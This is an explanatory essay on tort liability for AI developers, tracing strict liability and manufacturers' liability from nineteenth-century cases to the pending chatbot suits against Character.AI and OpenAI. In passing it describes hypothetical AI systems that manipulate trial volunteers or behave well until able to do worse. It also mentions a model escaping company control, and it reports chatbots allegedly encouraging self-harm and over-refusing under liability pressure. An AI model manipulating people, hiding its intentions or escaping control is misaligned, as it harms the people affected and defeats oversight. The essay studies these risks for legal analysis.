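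The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so they would find it hard to call catastrophic harm unforeseeable. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds that companies train their models to do cybersecurity work and that guardrails against misuse are bound to be imperfect. This is good evidence that some risk remains despite reasonable care, but it does not show how much.

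The Restatement's test concerns the risk that remains when everyone takes care, and a terrorist using a model to design a weapon is not taking care. Courts have similarly refused to impose strict liability for selling guns, reasoning that the danger comes from misuse. Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they have generally refused it for sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to their users. Weil's argument is stronger when a model does harm that no one wanted. He imagines a drug company using an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects.

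Weil also doubts that a negligence case would reach the most important decision, which is whether to build the model at all. If he hits someone with his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, he expects courts to ask how carefully a developer tested its model, but not whether it should have built it. In a July 2026 draft that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that if science cannot predict or prevent a behavior, there is no precaution a court can blame the developer for omitting.

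Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, a judge said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

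Ramakrishnan's argument answers Weil's claim that negligence can never apply to the decision to release a model, but it is less clear how often it would help. A drug too harmful for anyone to use is an easy case, while a frontier model may be useful to millions of people and dangerous in the hands of a few. A jury would have to weigh the model's benefits against a risk nobody can measure. The argument also complicates the case for strict liability. If a careful developer would have withheld the model, reasonable care could have removed the danger, and the activity arguably fails the first part of the test.

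### Who gets the benefit

Bramwell assumed that whoever ran a profitable machine could pay for its damage out of the profits. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. For example, most people who ask a chatbot about the safe dose of a common medicine benefit from the answer, but a few use it to harm themselves. A developer that had to pay for every such injury would probably make its chatbot refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer had been unreasonable.

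*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes that governments subsidise the kinds of AI development whose benefits go to other people. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy for medical AI would not make the chatbot more likely to discuss doses, because the developer would still save money each time the chatbot refused a risky question. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change that, and no government is likely to administer one.

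The objection is much weaker if strict liability covers only exceptional dangers. The ability to design a new pathogen might count as abnormally dangerous, but a list of safe doses would not. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would struggle with the cases in between. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software is harder to classify. Defenders need the same ability in order to fix those flaws, and once attackers have it too, releasing the model more widely may make everyone safer.

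A statute could draw the line by the size of the harm. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), published by a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from technology, presents a model bill for states. The bill would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, and would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Ordinary negligence law would still govern a chatbot's answers about medicine.

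### When the damage is more than a developer can pay

Catastrophes create a problem for both rules, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan argues that in such cases strict liability gives developers worse incentives than negligence does. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the chance of a disaster that would cost $200 billion.

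| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss if always liable | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme under strict liability. Under negligence it has a reason to do more, because it may escape liability by showing that it took care. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a disaster, which is less than it would expect to pay for the basic programme and damages combined.

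But the comprehensive programme costs only $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage, so a developer that omitted it would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. If the jury required it too, the developer would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, at a total expected cost of $60 million. With these figures, negligence improves on strict liability only if juries accept less safety than the danger justifies.

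Weil's solution is to make developers pay punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, after near misses. A more cunning clinical-trial system might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. The injured volunteers would therefore receive damages based on the catastrophe that the incident showed was possible.

The method depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, courts can charge for a disaster costing up to $10 trillion, or a million deaths valued at $10 million each. If there are only ten, the limit is $100 billion, or ten thousand deaths. Weil accepts that his proposal will not deter the worst disasters if near misses are rare, and that developers might learn to prevent small incidents without doing much to prevent large ones.

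A bigger obstacle is the law of punitive damages. Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, notes that these damages currently require malice or recklessness and that no court has based them on a harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely way to change this. Even a statute might not be enough, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. A $10 billion award to a few injured volunteers would far exceed that ratio.

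His proposal for compulsory insurance looks more practical. A developer would have to find an insurer before training or releasing a dangerous model, and the required coverage would rise with the model's capabilities. The insurer would have its own money at stake, so the developer could no longer ignore losses beyond its $5 billion. But insurers may refuse to cover such risks. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that liability without fault suits only risks that somebody can reduce and insure. He would not apply it to AI financial advisers, because a market crash hurts all their clients at once. An AI catastrophe could be hard to insure for the same reason.

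### What victims would have to prove

Under strict liability, victims would still have to show that the developer's model caused their injury, but not that the developer's carelessness did. Weil points out that even if a developer skipped an important test, a victim may be unable to prove that the test would have revealed the fault.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts can manage this, because they often accept weaker evidence of causation when a plaintiff has strong evidence of negligence. He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model behaves in an obviously defective way, as juries may after an unexplained train collision. Victims would still have to link the injury to the model under either rule, and strict liability could make that harder. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of how people use it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine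 how the model works, anyone can run a copy and the developer may never know who did. Publishing could therefore protect the developer from strict liability by making the harm difficult to trace, whereas a jury deciding a negligence claim could treat reckless publication as the careless act.

### Can something a billion people use be uncommon?

More than a billion people now use AI, which seems to make it too common for strict liability under the Third Restatement. Weil responds that the relevant activity is training and deploying frontier models, which few organisations have the computing power to do. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, including ones outside the United States, and thinks it will become increasingly hard to call the activity uncommon.

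Weil is right that using a chatbot and building one are different activities. Blasting, for example, remains uncommon even though many people live and work in buildings that required it. But the Third Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common, even when a single company supplies a whole town, because the wires reach nearly every home. A company whose chatbot answers questions from hundreds of millions of people looks more like the electricity supplier than the blaster. If so, the small number of developers and the cost of training would matter little in deciding whether building a chatbot is common.

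Courts do not have to classify all AI together, however. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues for liability rules that vary with the application and the kind of harm. When a company uses a frontier model only for research inside its own laboratory, the public does not use the model but is still exposed to the danger, like the people downstream of the Holmfirth dam. If that model escaped the company's control and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital would have a much better argument for strict liability than a customer who received bad advice from a chatbot.

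The common-usage condition could also favor less cautious developers. Suppose one developer gives a model with dangerous hacking abilities to twenty carefully chosen security firms, and another releases a similar model to everyone. The first developer's activity is easier to call uncommon, while the second could cite its millions of users as evidence of common usage. In a state that follows the Second Restatement, a judge could treat that usage as only one factor and still hold the second developer strictly liable. Under the Third Restatement, wide release might protect it from strict liability altogether.

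## Manufacturers' liability to strangers: from the stagecoach to the mass-produced car

Courts refused to make drivers strictly liable, but in the 1960s they began to hold carmakers liable for injuries caused by defective cars without proof of carelessness. A century earlier, a manufacturer seldom had to pay an injured stranger, even if its carelessness had caused the injury, because of privity, the requirement that the injured person have a direct contract with the manufacturer.

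### The broken mail coach

In August 1840 a coachman named Winterbottom was driving the mail to Holyhead when his coach broke down. He fell from his seat and was lame for life. A contractor named Wright had agreed with the Postmaster General to supply the coach and keep it in repair. Other contractors, who supplied the horses and coachmen, had hired Winterbottom. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the Court of Exchequer held that Winterbottom could not sue Wright because he had no contract with him.

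Wright's lawyer had warned that if a plaintiff could sue across three contracts, he could sue across any number. He cited a recent railway accident near Versailles, after which every victim might sue the maker of the defective axle. The judges shared his concern. Lord Abinger foresaw "an infinity of actions" and thought it unfair to reopen accounts that a supplier and his customer had settled. Baron Alderson said that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, there was "no reason why we should not go fifty". He added that Winterbottom could have avoided the hardship by becoming a party to the contract, although this was unrealistic for a coachman.

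Winterbottom's lawyers had also drafted the claim badly. They based Wright's duty entirely on the contract, and Baron Rolfe pointed out that Wright owed that duty to the Postmaster General. Judges could therefore have read the decision narrowly, to mean that a stranger cannot sue for breach of someone else's contract. Most later judges instead read it as a rule that a careless manufacturer owes no duty to strangers.

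### Poison, scaffolds and coffee urns

English courts already made an exception for fraud. In 1837 a seller who had lied about a gun's safety had to pay damages when it burst in the hands of the buyer's son. New York's highest court created a much larger exception in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852).

Mary Ann Thomas's doctor prescribed extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine. Her husband bought a jar labelled dandelion from the local druggist, but it contained belladonna, a deadly poison that looks, smells and tastes similar. She had spasms and became deranged, but recovered. Winchester, a dealer in New York City, had mislabelled the jar, which then passed through two druggists. The jury awarded $800, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*.

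Chief Judge Ruggles upheld the award without rejecting the privity rule. He wrote that a man who carelessly builds a wagon and sells it owes nothing to someone who later hires it and is injured when it overturns. Mislabelled poison was different because it put human life in "imminent danger". The danger also fell on strangers, since the druggist who bought the jar would not take the poison himself.

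But a badly built wagon can also kill people, and New York's judges spent the next six decades deciding which products to treat like the poison rather than the wagon.

| Year | Product | Could a stranger recover? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Poison labelled as medicine | Yes | The mistake put life in imminent danger |
| 1870 | Circular saw with a flawed balance wheel | No | The buyer knew of the flaw, and the wheel lasted five years |
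| 1873 | Steam boiler | No | The buyer had tested it, and the risk was too remote |
| 1882 | Painters' scaffold, ninety feet high | Yes | The builder knew that workmen would use it |
| 1908 | Bottle of aerated water | Yes | It could explode in ordinary use |
| 1909 | Restaurant coffee urn | Yes | It endangered many people if badly made |

This was the same boiler as in *Losee v. Buchanan*. Losee, the neighbour whose property it damaged, lost his claim against its owner because New York rejected strict liability, and his claim against its makers because he was not a party to the sale.

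Poison is always dangerous, but a scaffold or a coffee urn is dangerous only if it is badly made. Once the exception for dangerous goods covered such things, it was hard to explain why it did not cover a wagon. English judges changed the law less. In 1904 the Court of Appeal followed *Winterbottom* and rejected a van driver's claim against the firm responsible for repairing his van, after a wheel came off and injured him. One judge could not see how trade could continue if such claims succeeded.

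### MacPherson's wheel

In May 1910 Donald MacPherson, a gravestone cutter, bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York. Clarke's *Unmanageable Risks* (2005) describes it as a runabout with a top speed of fifty miles an hour. He was driving it when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had not tested the wheel, which it had bought from a reputable company. That company had supplied Buick with 80,000 other wheels, none known to be defective.

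In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court upheld a verdict for MacPherson by five votes to one. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who later wrote the *Pokora* opinion, derived a general duty from the earlier cases about the poison, the scaffold and the urn. If a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made, and its maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the maker must make it carefully. A fast car with three seats plainly met this description. Cardozo observed that Buick claimed to owe a duty only to the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car.

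Cardozo said that precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel, but he insisted that the principle of imminent danger had not changed, only the things it applied to. This understated the change he had made, because Ruggles had used a wagon as an example of what the principle did not cover. Cardozo overruled no earlier case. He confined the boiler case to its facts, explained *Winterbottom* partly by how the coachman had framed his claim, and noted that Wright had not made the coach.

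Courts often change a rule by making exceptions that each seem consistent with it, until a judge notices that the exceptions share a principle and decides the next case by that principle. Cardozo claimed only to be applying *Thomas*, but a textbook quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) says that he "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases". This method lets judges correct a bad rule while respecting precedent. But a lawyer advising a manufacturer in 1910 could have found the old rule in every textbook and still had to guess whether it covered cars.

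Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, dissenting, saw that the court was changing the law and thought the legislature should do it. He pointed out that the car had been going only eight miles an hour, a speed at which a bad wheel is no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage. This is a fair criticism of Cardozo's emphasis on the car, because the privity rule had also barred Winterbottom's claim over a coach. Gifford more convincingly attributes the change to factories and railways, which had separated makers from users. People had once bought household goods from local craftsmen whom they could sue under the contract. By 1916 they were buying goods from dealers who had bought them from distant factories.

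MacPherson still had to prove negligence. The court accepted evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. But Clarke cites a 1933 government study which found that fungi can weaken wood before the decay is easy to see. If that had happened to MacPherson's wheel, Buick might have inspected it properly and missed the fault, in which case MacPherson would have recovered nothing.

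*MacPherson* came seventy-four years after *Winterbottom*, and it bound only New York. A federal appeals court had rejected a very similar claim about a Cadillac wheel in 1915, and it reversed itself in 1919. The new rule spread slowly. Massachusetts did not abandon the privity rule in negligence until 1946. William Prosser, the leading American writer on torts, said in 1960 that *MacPherson* had "swept the country", but Mississippi kept the privity rule until 1966.

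### The snail in the ginger beer

On an August evening in 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. Donoghue alleged that she had already drunk some of it when her friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail came out with it. She had no contract with the café, because her friend had paid, and the café owner could not have seen the snail through the bottle's dark glass. She sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500. The Scottish court had recently rejected claims from people who said they had found mice in their ginger beer, and it dismissed her claim too.

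In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that Donoghue's claim against the manufacturer could proceed. Lord Atkin complained that English judges had sorted duties of care into ever narrower categories without saying what the categories had in common. He reasoned that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone "so closely and directly affected" by their actions that they ought to have that person in mind. A manufacturer therefore owes consumers a duty of care if its product will reach them as it left the factory, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine it on the way.

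Atkin praised Cardozo's opinion but left open whether MacPherson would have won in Britain, because a court there might find that the dealer could have inspected the car. Like Cardozo, he preserved the old authorities by reading them narrowly. He even called the result in *Winterbottom* "manifestly right", since the coachman had alleged no duty outside the contract.

Lord Buckmaster's dissent was closer to how most English judges had read the cases. He accepted that courts could apply the common law's principles to new conditions, but not that they could add to those principles to help a deserving plaintiff. He wanted to discard an 1869 decision in favour of a woman injured by a hairwash her husband had bought, saying that "few cases can have lived so dangerously and lived so long". Like Alderson ninety years earlier, he asked why a court that took one step should not take fifty. Lord Tomlin,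 also dissenting, again cited the Versailles axle. New York had by then allowed such claims for sixteen years, and neither dissenter mentioned any sign that the claims had ruined manufacturers there.

Nobody ever proved that there was a snail in Donoghue's bottle. The Lords assumed her allegations were true in order to decide the point of law, and the parties settled before trial.

### From carelessness to defects

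In the United States, the next challenge was to the rule that an injured person had to prove negligence. It began with the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. According to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages, and a jury awarded her $2,900 against the bottler.

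In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the plaintiff relied on res ipsa loquitur because somebody at the restaurant had thrown the broken bottle away. The bottler showed that it had controlled the gas pressure and inspected the glass by eye, and the bottles' maker tested about one new bottle in 600 at nine times the normal pressure. The California Supreme Court still held that the jury could infer negligence.

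Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. He argued that if a jury could find a bottler negligent no matter how much evidence of care the bottler produced, the court was already close to imposing strict liability and should say so. In his view, manufacturers were better placed than the public to prevent defects, and they could insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost among their customers through prices. Consumers could no longer judge goods for themselves, he reasoned, because they did not understand how factories worked and advertising had taught them to trust brands.

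Traynor found support in the law of warranty, which implied a promise by the seller that goods were reasonably safe. A shopkeeper therefore had to compensate a customer injured by a defective product, even if the shopkeeper could not have discovered the defect. The shopkeeper could then recover the money from the wholesaler or the manufacturer. Traynor thought it wasteful to make several people sue one another when the victim could sue the manufacturer directly. Courts already allowed direct suits over food, using fictions such as the idea that a warranty travelled with the goods.

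No other judge joined his opinion. Sixteen years later, New Jersey's highest court took a large step in the same direction in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth as a present for his wife, Helen. She was driving it ten days later when the steering failed and the car hit a wall. The damage made it impossible to show what had gone wrong, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claim. The printed contract promised only to replace defective parts for ninety days or 4,000 miles, and the major carmakers all used the same terms. The court held that the implied warranty protected Helen although she had not bought the car, and that the carmaker and the dealer could not use the small print to avoid it.

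Traynor persuaded the rest of his court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). According to CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, William Greenman was using a combination power tool, a gift from his wife, as a lathe when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to give notice of a breach of warranty. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, held that the delay did not matter because a manufacturer was strictly liable in tort if it sold a product knowing that people would use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the product injured someone.

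In 1965 the American Law Institute put a similar rule into section 402A of the Second Restatement. Under it, a seller of an unreasonably dangerous, defective product was liable even if it had taken "all possible care". By the mid-1980s virtually every state had adopted strict liability for products. Section 402A came only five years after *Henningsen*, whereas exceptions had undermined the privity rule for decades before *MacPherson*.

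Courts also widened the range of accidents for which manufacturers could be liable. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a Chevrolet Corvair's steering column into the driver's head. He claimed that the column's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors replied that nobody buys a car in order to crash it, an argument that another federal appeals court had accepted two years earlier. The court in *Larsen* answered that crashes are a foreseeable result of driving. A carmaker therefore had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, though it did not have to build a car that could survive any crash.

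### Three kinds of defect

*Larsen* was a negligence decision about the design of every Corvair, whereas MacPherson's wheel and Escola's bottle were defective examples of ordinary goods. Courts now distinguish three kinds of defect.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example | Does proof of care protect the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One item differs from its intended design | A car leaves the factory with a cracked brake pipe | No |
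| Design | The plan itself makes every unit unreasonably dangerous | Every car of a model has a fuel tank that bursts in minor collisions | In most states, largely yes |
| Warning | The instructions leave out a serious danger | The manual does not say that a jack slips on gravel | Usually yes, if a careful maker would not have known of the danger |

A manufacturing defect is comparatively easy to identify, because a court can compare the faulty item with its design or with other units. If every unit matches the design, the court needs another standard to judge whether the product is defective.

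Section 402A suggested the *consumer expectations* test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The test works for a chair that collapses under a person of normal weight, but it is less useful for complicated machines. In *Heaton v. Ford Motor Co.* (1967), a truck hit a rock five or six inches across at highway speed. Oregon's highest court said that jurors would have to guess how well an ordinary person would expect the truck to withstand the impact. Under this test, a manufacturer can also escape liability for an obvious danger it could have removed cheaply, because buyers expect the danger.

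From the mid-1970s courts increasingly preferred the *risk-utility* test, which compares the danger of a design with the cost of making it safer. The Third Restatement's volume on products, published in 1998, requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Suppose a carmaker could fit collapsible steering columns to 100,000 cars for $20 each, or $2 million in all. If the columns would prevent ten injuries costing $300,000 each, or $3 million in all, a car without one is defective. If the columns cost $40 each, or $4 million in all, it is not.

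This is almost exactly Learned Hand's test for negligence. The plaintiff does not have to show who in the design office was careless, but she must show that a sensible designer would have chosen a different design. That design must also have been technically feasible, so a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody knew how to build a safer version.

In the 1960s the scholars John Wade and Page Keeton each tried to keep design liability strict by proposing that courts treat the manufacturer as having known about the product's dangers, even unforeseeable ones. The jury would then ask whether selling the product with that knowledge would have been reasonable. New Jersey adopted the idea for designs in 1978. In 1982 its highest court went further and held that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of dangers that nobody could have known about. In a 1984 drug case,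 the same court said it would judge the manufacturer by what was knowable when it sold the product. Most courts now limit the duty to warn in the same way.

The distinction matters for AI because the copies of a program are normally identical. If courts treat software as a product at all, few claims will concern a faulty copy. Most will concern design or warnings, where liability again depends on fault. A patient harmed by the pharmacy agent's tenfold overdose could point to the program that blocks abnormal doses as a reasonable alternative design. But if the agent made a subtler error that no known technique could have prevented, the patient would have no safer design to propose. Under the Wade–Keeton approach, the developer could still be liable if it would have been unreasonable to sell the agent knowing about the error.

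### Whether the expansion went too far

Manufacturers and their insurers argued in the 1980s that strict liability was driving companies out of business and keeping useful products off the market. Many legislators agreed. Some states limited damages, and Idaho generally let people sue only during a product's "useful safe life", usually ten years.

In 1987 the law professor George Priest attacked Traynor's idea of manufacturers as insurers. He argued that strict liability forces people to buy accident insurance with every product, and that this is a poor kind of insurance. A surgeon and a cleaner pay the same price for a ladder, but after the same fall the surgeon receives far more for lost earnings. When the built-in insurance costs more than customers will pay, the manufacturer may withdraw the product.

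It is hard to say how much harm strict liability did. Product liability cases filed in federal courts rose from 2,393 in 1975 to 14,145 in 1987. But a study by Theodore Eisenberg and James Henderson, which Gifford cites, found that both filings and plaintiffs' success rates fell during the 1980s. Even a rise in lawsuits would not show that the law was too generous, since it may mean that more people with good claims were finally suing.

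The critics' case is weakest for manufacturing defects. The legal historian Gary Schwartz thought most such defects came from negligence anyway, so strict liability mainly spared victims the expense of proving it. The critics had a better case on design and warnings. The early strict liability decisions had mostly concerned individual faulty items, and few plaintiffs challenged designs until the late 1960s. Yet Section 402A used the word "defective" for all three kinds of defect, before courts had much experience deciding whether a whole design was too dangerous. Gifford calls the result a "faux revolution" because by the end of the century, in design cases, most courts were again asking whether the manufacturer had behaved reasonably.

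## AI systems as products: what courts have decided so far

Strict liability for defects applies only to products. A Plymouth or a bottle of Coca-Cola was clearly a product, but for decades most American courts did not consider computer programs to be products. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed. Other judges have yet to say whether they agree in dozens of pending chatbot suits.

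### The mushroom book

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they could not sue the book's American publisher under product liability law. The paper and binding were a product, but the fault was in the information, and the court feared that authors would keep useful ideas to themselves if they had to pay for every error. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher had no duty to check what its authors wrote.

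The court explained that publishers of aeronautical charts had been liable for crashes caused by misleading charts because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It added that software that does not do what its designers intended might also be a product, though this was dictum because the case did not involve software. By the same comparison, a program that calculates a drug dose resembles the chart and one that discusses philosophy resembles the book, but a chatbot can do both in the same conversation.

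Software also looked like a service, because companies often hired programmers to write it to order, and many customers now pay for access to a program that runs on the seller's computers. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says courts have traditionally hesitated to apply strict liability to software and other intangible goods.

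If a chatbot is a service, an injured user generally has to prove negligence. This matters less than it seems to, because most states judge a product's design by much the same standard as a defendant's care. But the label can affect how a jury may use evidence. In a negligence case, a California jury normally can't treat a later safety improvement as evidence that the defendant was careless. In 1974 the state's highest court held that this restriction does not apply to strict liability. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Families suing over earlier deaths would want a jury to consider that change.

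The third possibility, that a chatbot's output is speech, would help developers most. The US First Amendment limits liability for speech as well as laws against it. If it protects chatbots' words, most tort claims over them, including negligence claims, would probably fail, according to *Suicides, settlements and unresolved chatbot issues*, from the think tank AEI. Plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to base their claims on how an app works rather than on what it said.

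### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer was fourteen when he started using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

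In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She did not decide at that stage whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

The company argued that its app was a service, relying on what McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe as the prevailing theory that software is not a product. The Restatements were little help to Conway. The Second Restatement lists cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products. The Third defines products as tangible goods but includes things such as electricity when people distribute and use them in a similar way to tangible goods.

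Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as saying "Uhm". Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

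She had little authority to rely on. A Florida trial court, in one decision she discussed, had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone. Another was a recommendation in a case about the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended the case before any judge adopted the recommendation. Trial courts had also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. A California court called Facebook a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined the platforms' features one by one.

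Her ruling on free speech was narrower than many reports suggested. She agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the US Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But she said that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) were speech.

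That left open whether the outputs are protected speech. Mealey's *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025) nevertheless reported that they "are not protected speech" and that Google's involvement made it liable. Conway had held only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could make Google liable for helping Character Technologies. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, described the ruling accurately but called its analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because a company with a good constitutional defence may settle rather than pay to reach trial.

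Conway's decision on duty may be as useful to plaintiffs as her decision on products. Garcia compared the company's control over its app to the custody that can make a hospital responsible for a patient's suicide, but cited no authority for this. Conway instead applied a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take care. She found that releasing the app was enough to create this duty, on the facts alleged. The rule is close to the broad duty that Abungu wants for AI agents, and Florida courts had adopted it decades earlier in a case about an electricity company.

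Other judges, including those in the same courthouse, are free to disagree with all of this. The companies asked to appeal immediately, but Conway refused in July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she refused because the case would continue even if the appeals court disagreed with her. The parties settled in January 2026, before any trial or appeal.

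### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims both strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and warnings. This lets them pursue the negligence claims even if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. If the conversations confirm this, the defence is serious, because the parents must show that a safer design would probably have saved him. But the chatbot's advice to seek help also suggests that it could detect the danger and continued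 the conversations.

The Raines propose a system that stops such conversations or sends them to a person for review. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they allege OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material in a similar way, which could help them show that a safer design was available. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) doubts that the usual tests for design defects suit chatbots, because no programmer chooses a particular answer. But the Raines don't have to find the cause of each sentence if a separate safeguard would have stopped the conversation. A jury would still have to consider how often the safeguard would cut off people the conversation was helping.

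In February 2026 a California judge joined the Raines' suit against OpenAI with eleven others, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), paused challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. It did not decide any question of liability. Although the proceeding has "product liability" in its title, OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service".

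Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still fighting on December 1. One is the family of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon.

Some of the people who died never used the chatbot. One of the joined suits concerns a woman in Connecticut whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his paranoia. In Florida, a victim's representative has sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

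A century and a half ago, a company in OpenAI's position might have answered simply that it had no contract with the victims. OpenAI now has to argue about foreseeability and duty, as the railway did when a man with a cigar set fire to its spilled gasoline. Its position is stronger if the gunman's messages looked innocent than if they described an attack.

A suit against Google shows how much the end of the privity rule helps people who did not choose the product. Love (2026), in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, reports that a thirteen-year-old in North Carolina exchanged thousands of messages with Google's AI tools on a laptop from her school, many about anxiety, depression and suicide. Her parents say Google gave neither them nor the school fair warning. Like the coachman Winterbottom, she was not the buyer, but Google can't defeat her claim merely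 for that reason.

### Suing a chatbot as a bad adviser

Many plaintiffs describe ChatGPT as a professional as well as a product. The Raines say it became their son's "confidant and therapist". In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that it had effectively practised medicine without a licence. They blame it for designing a schedule to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

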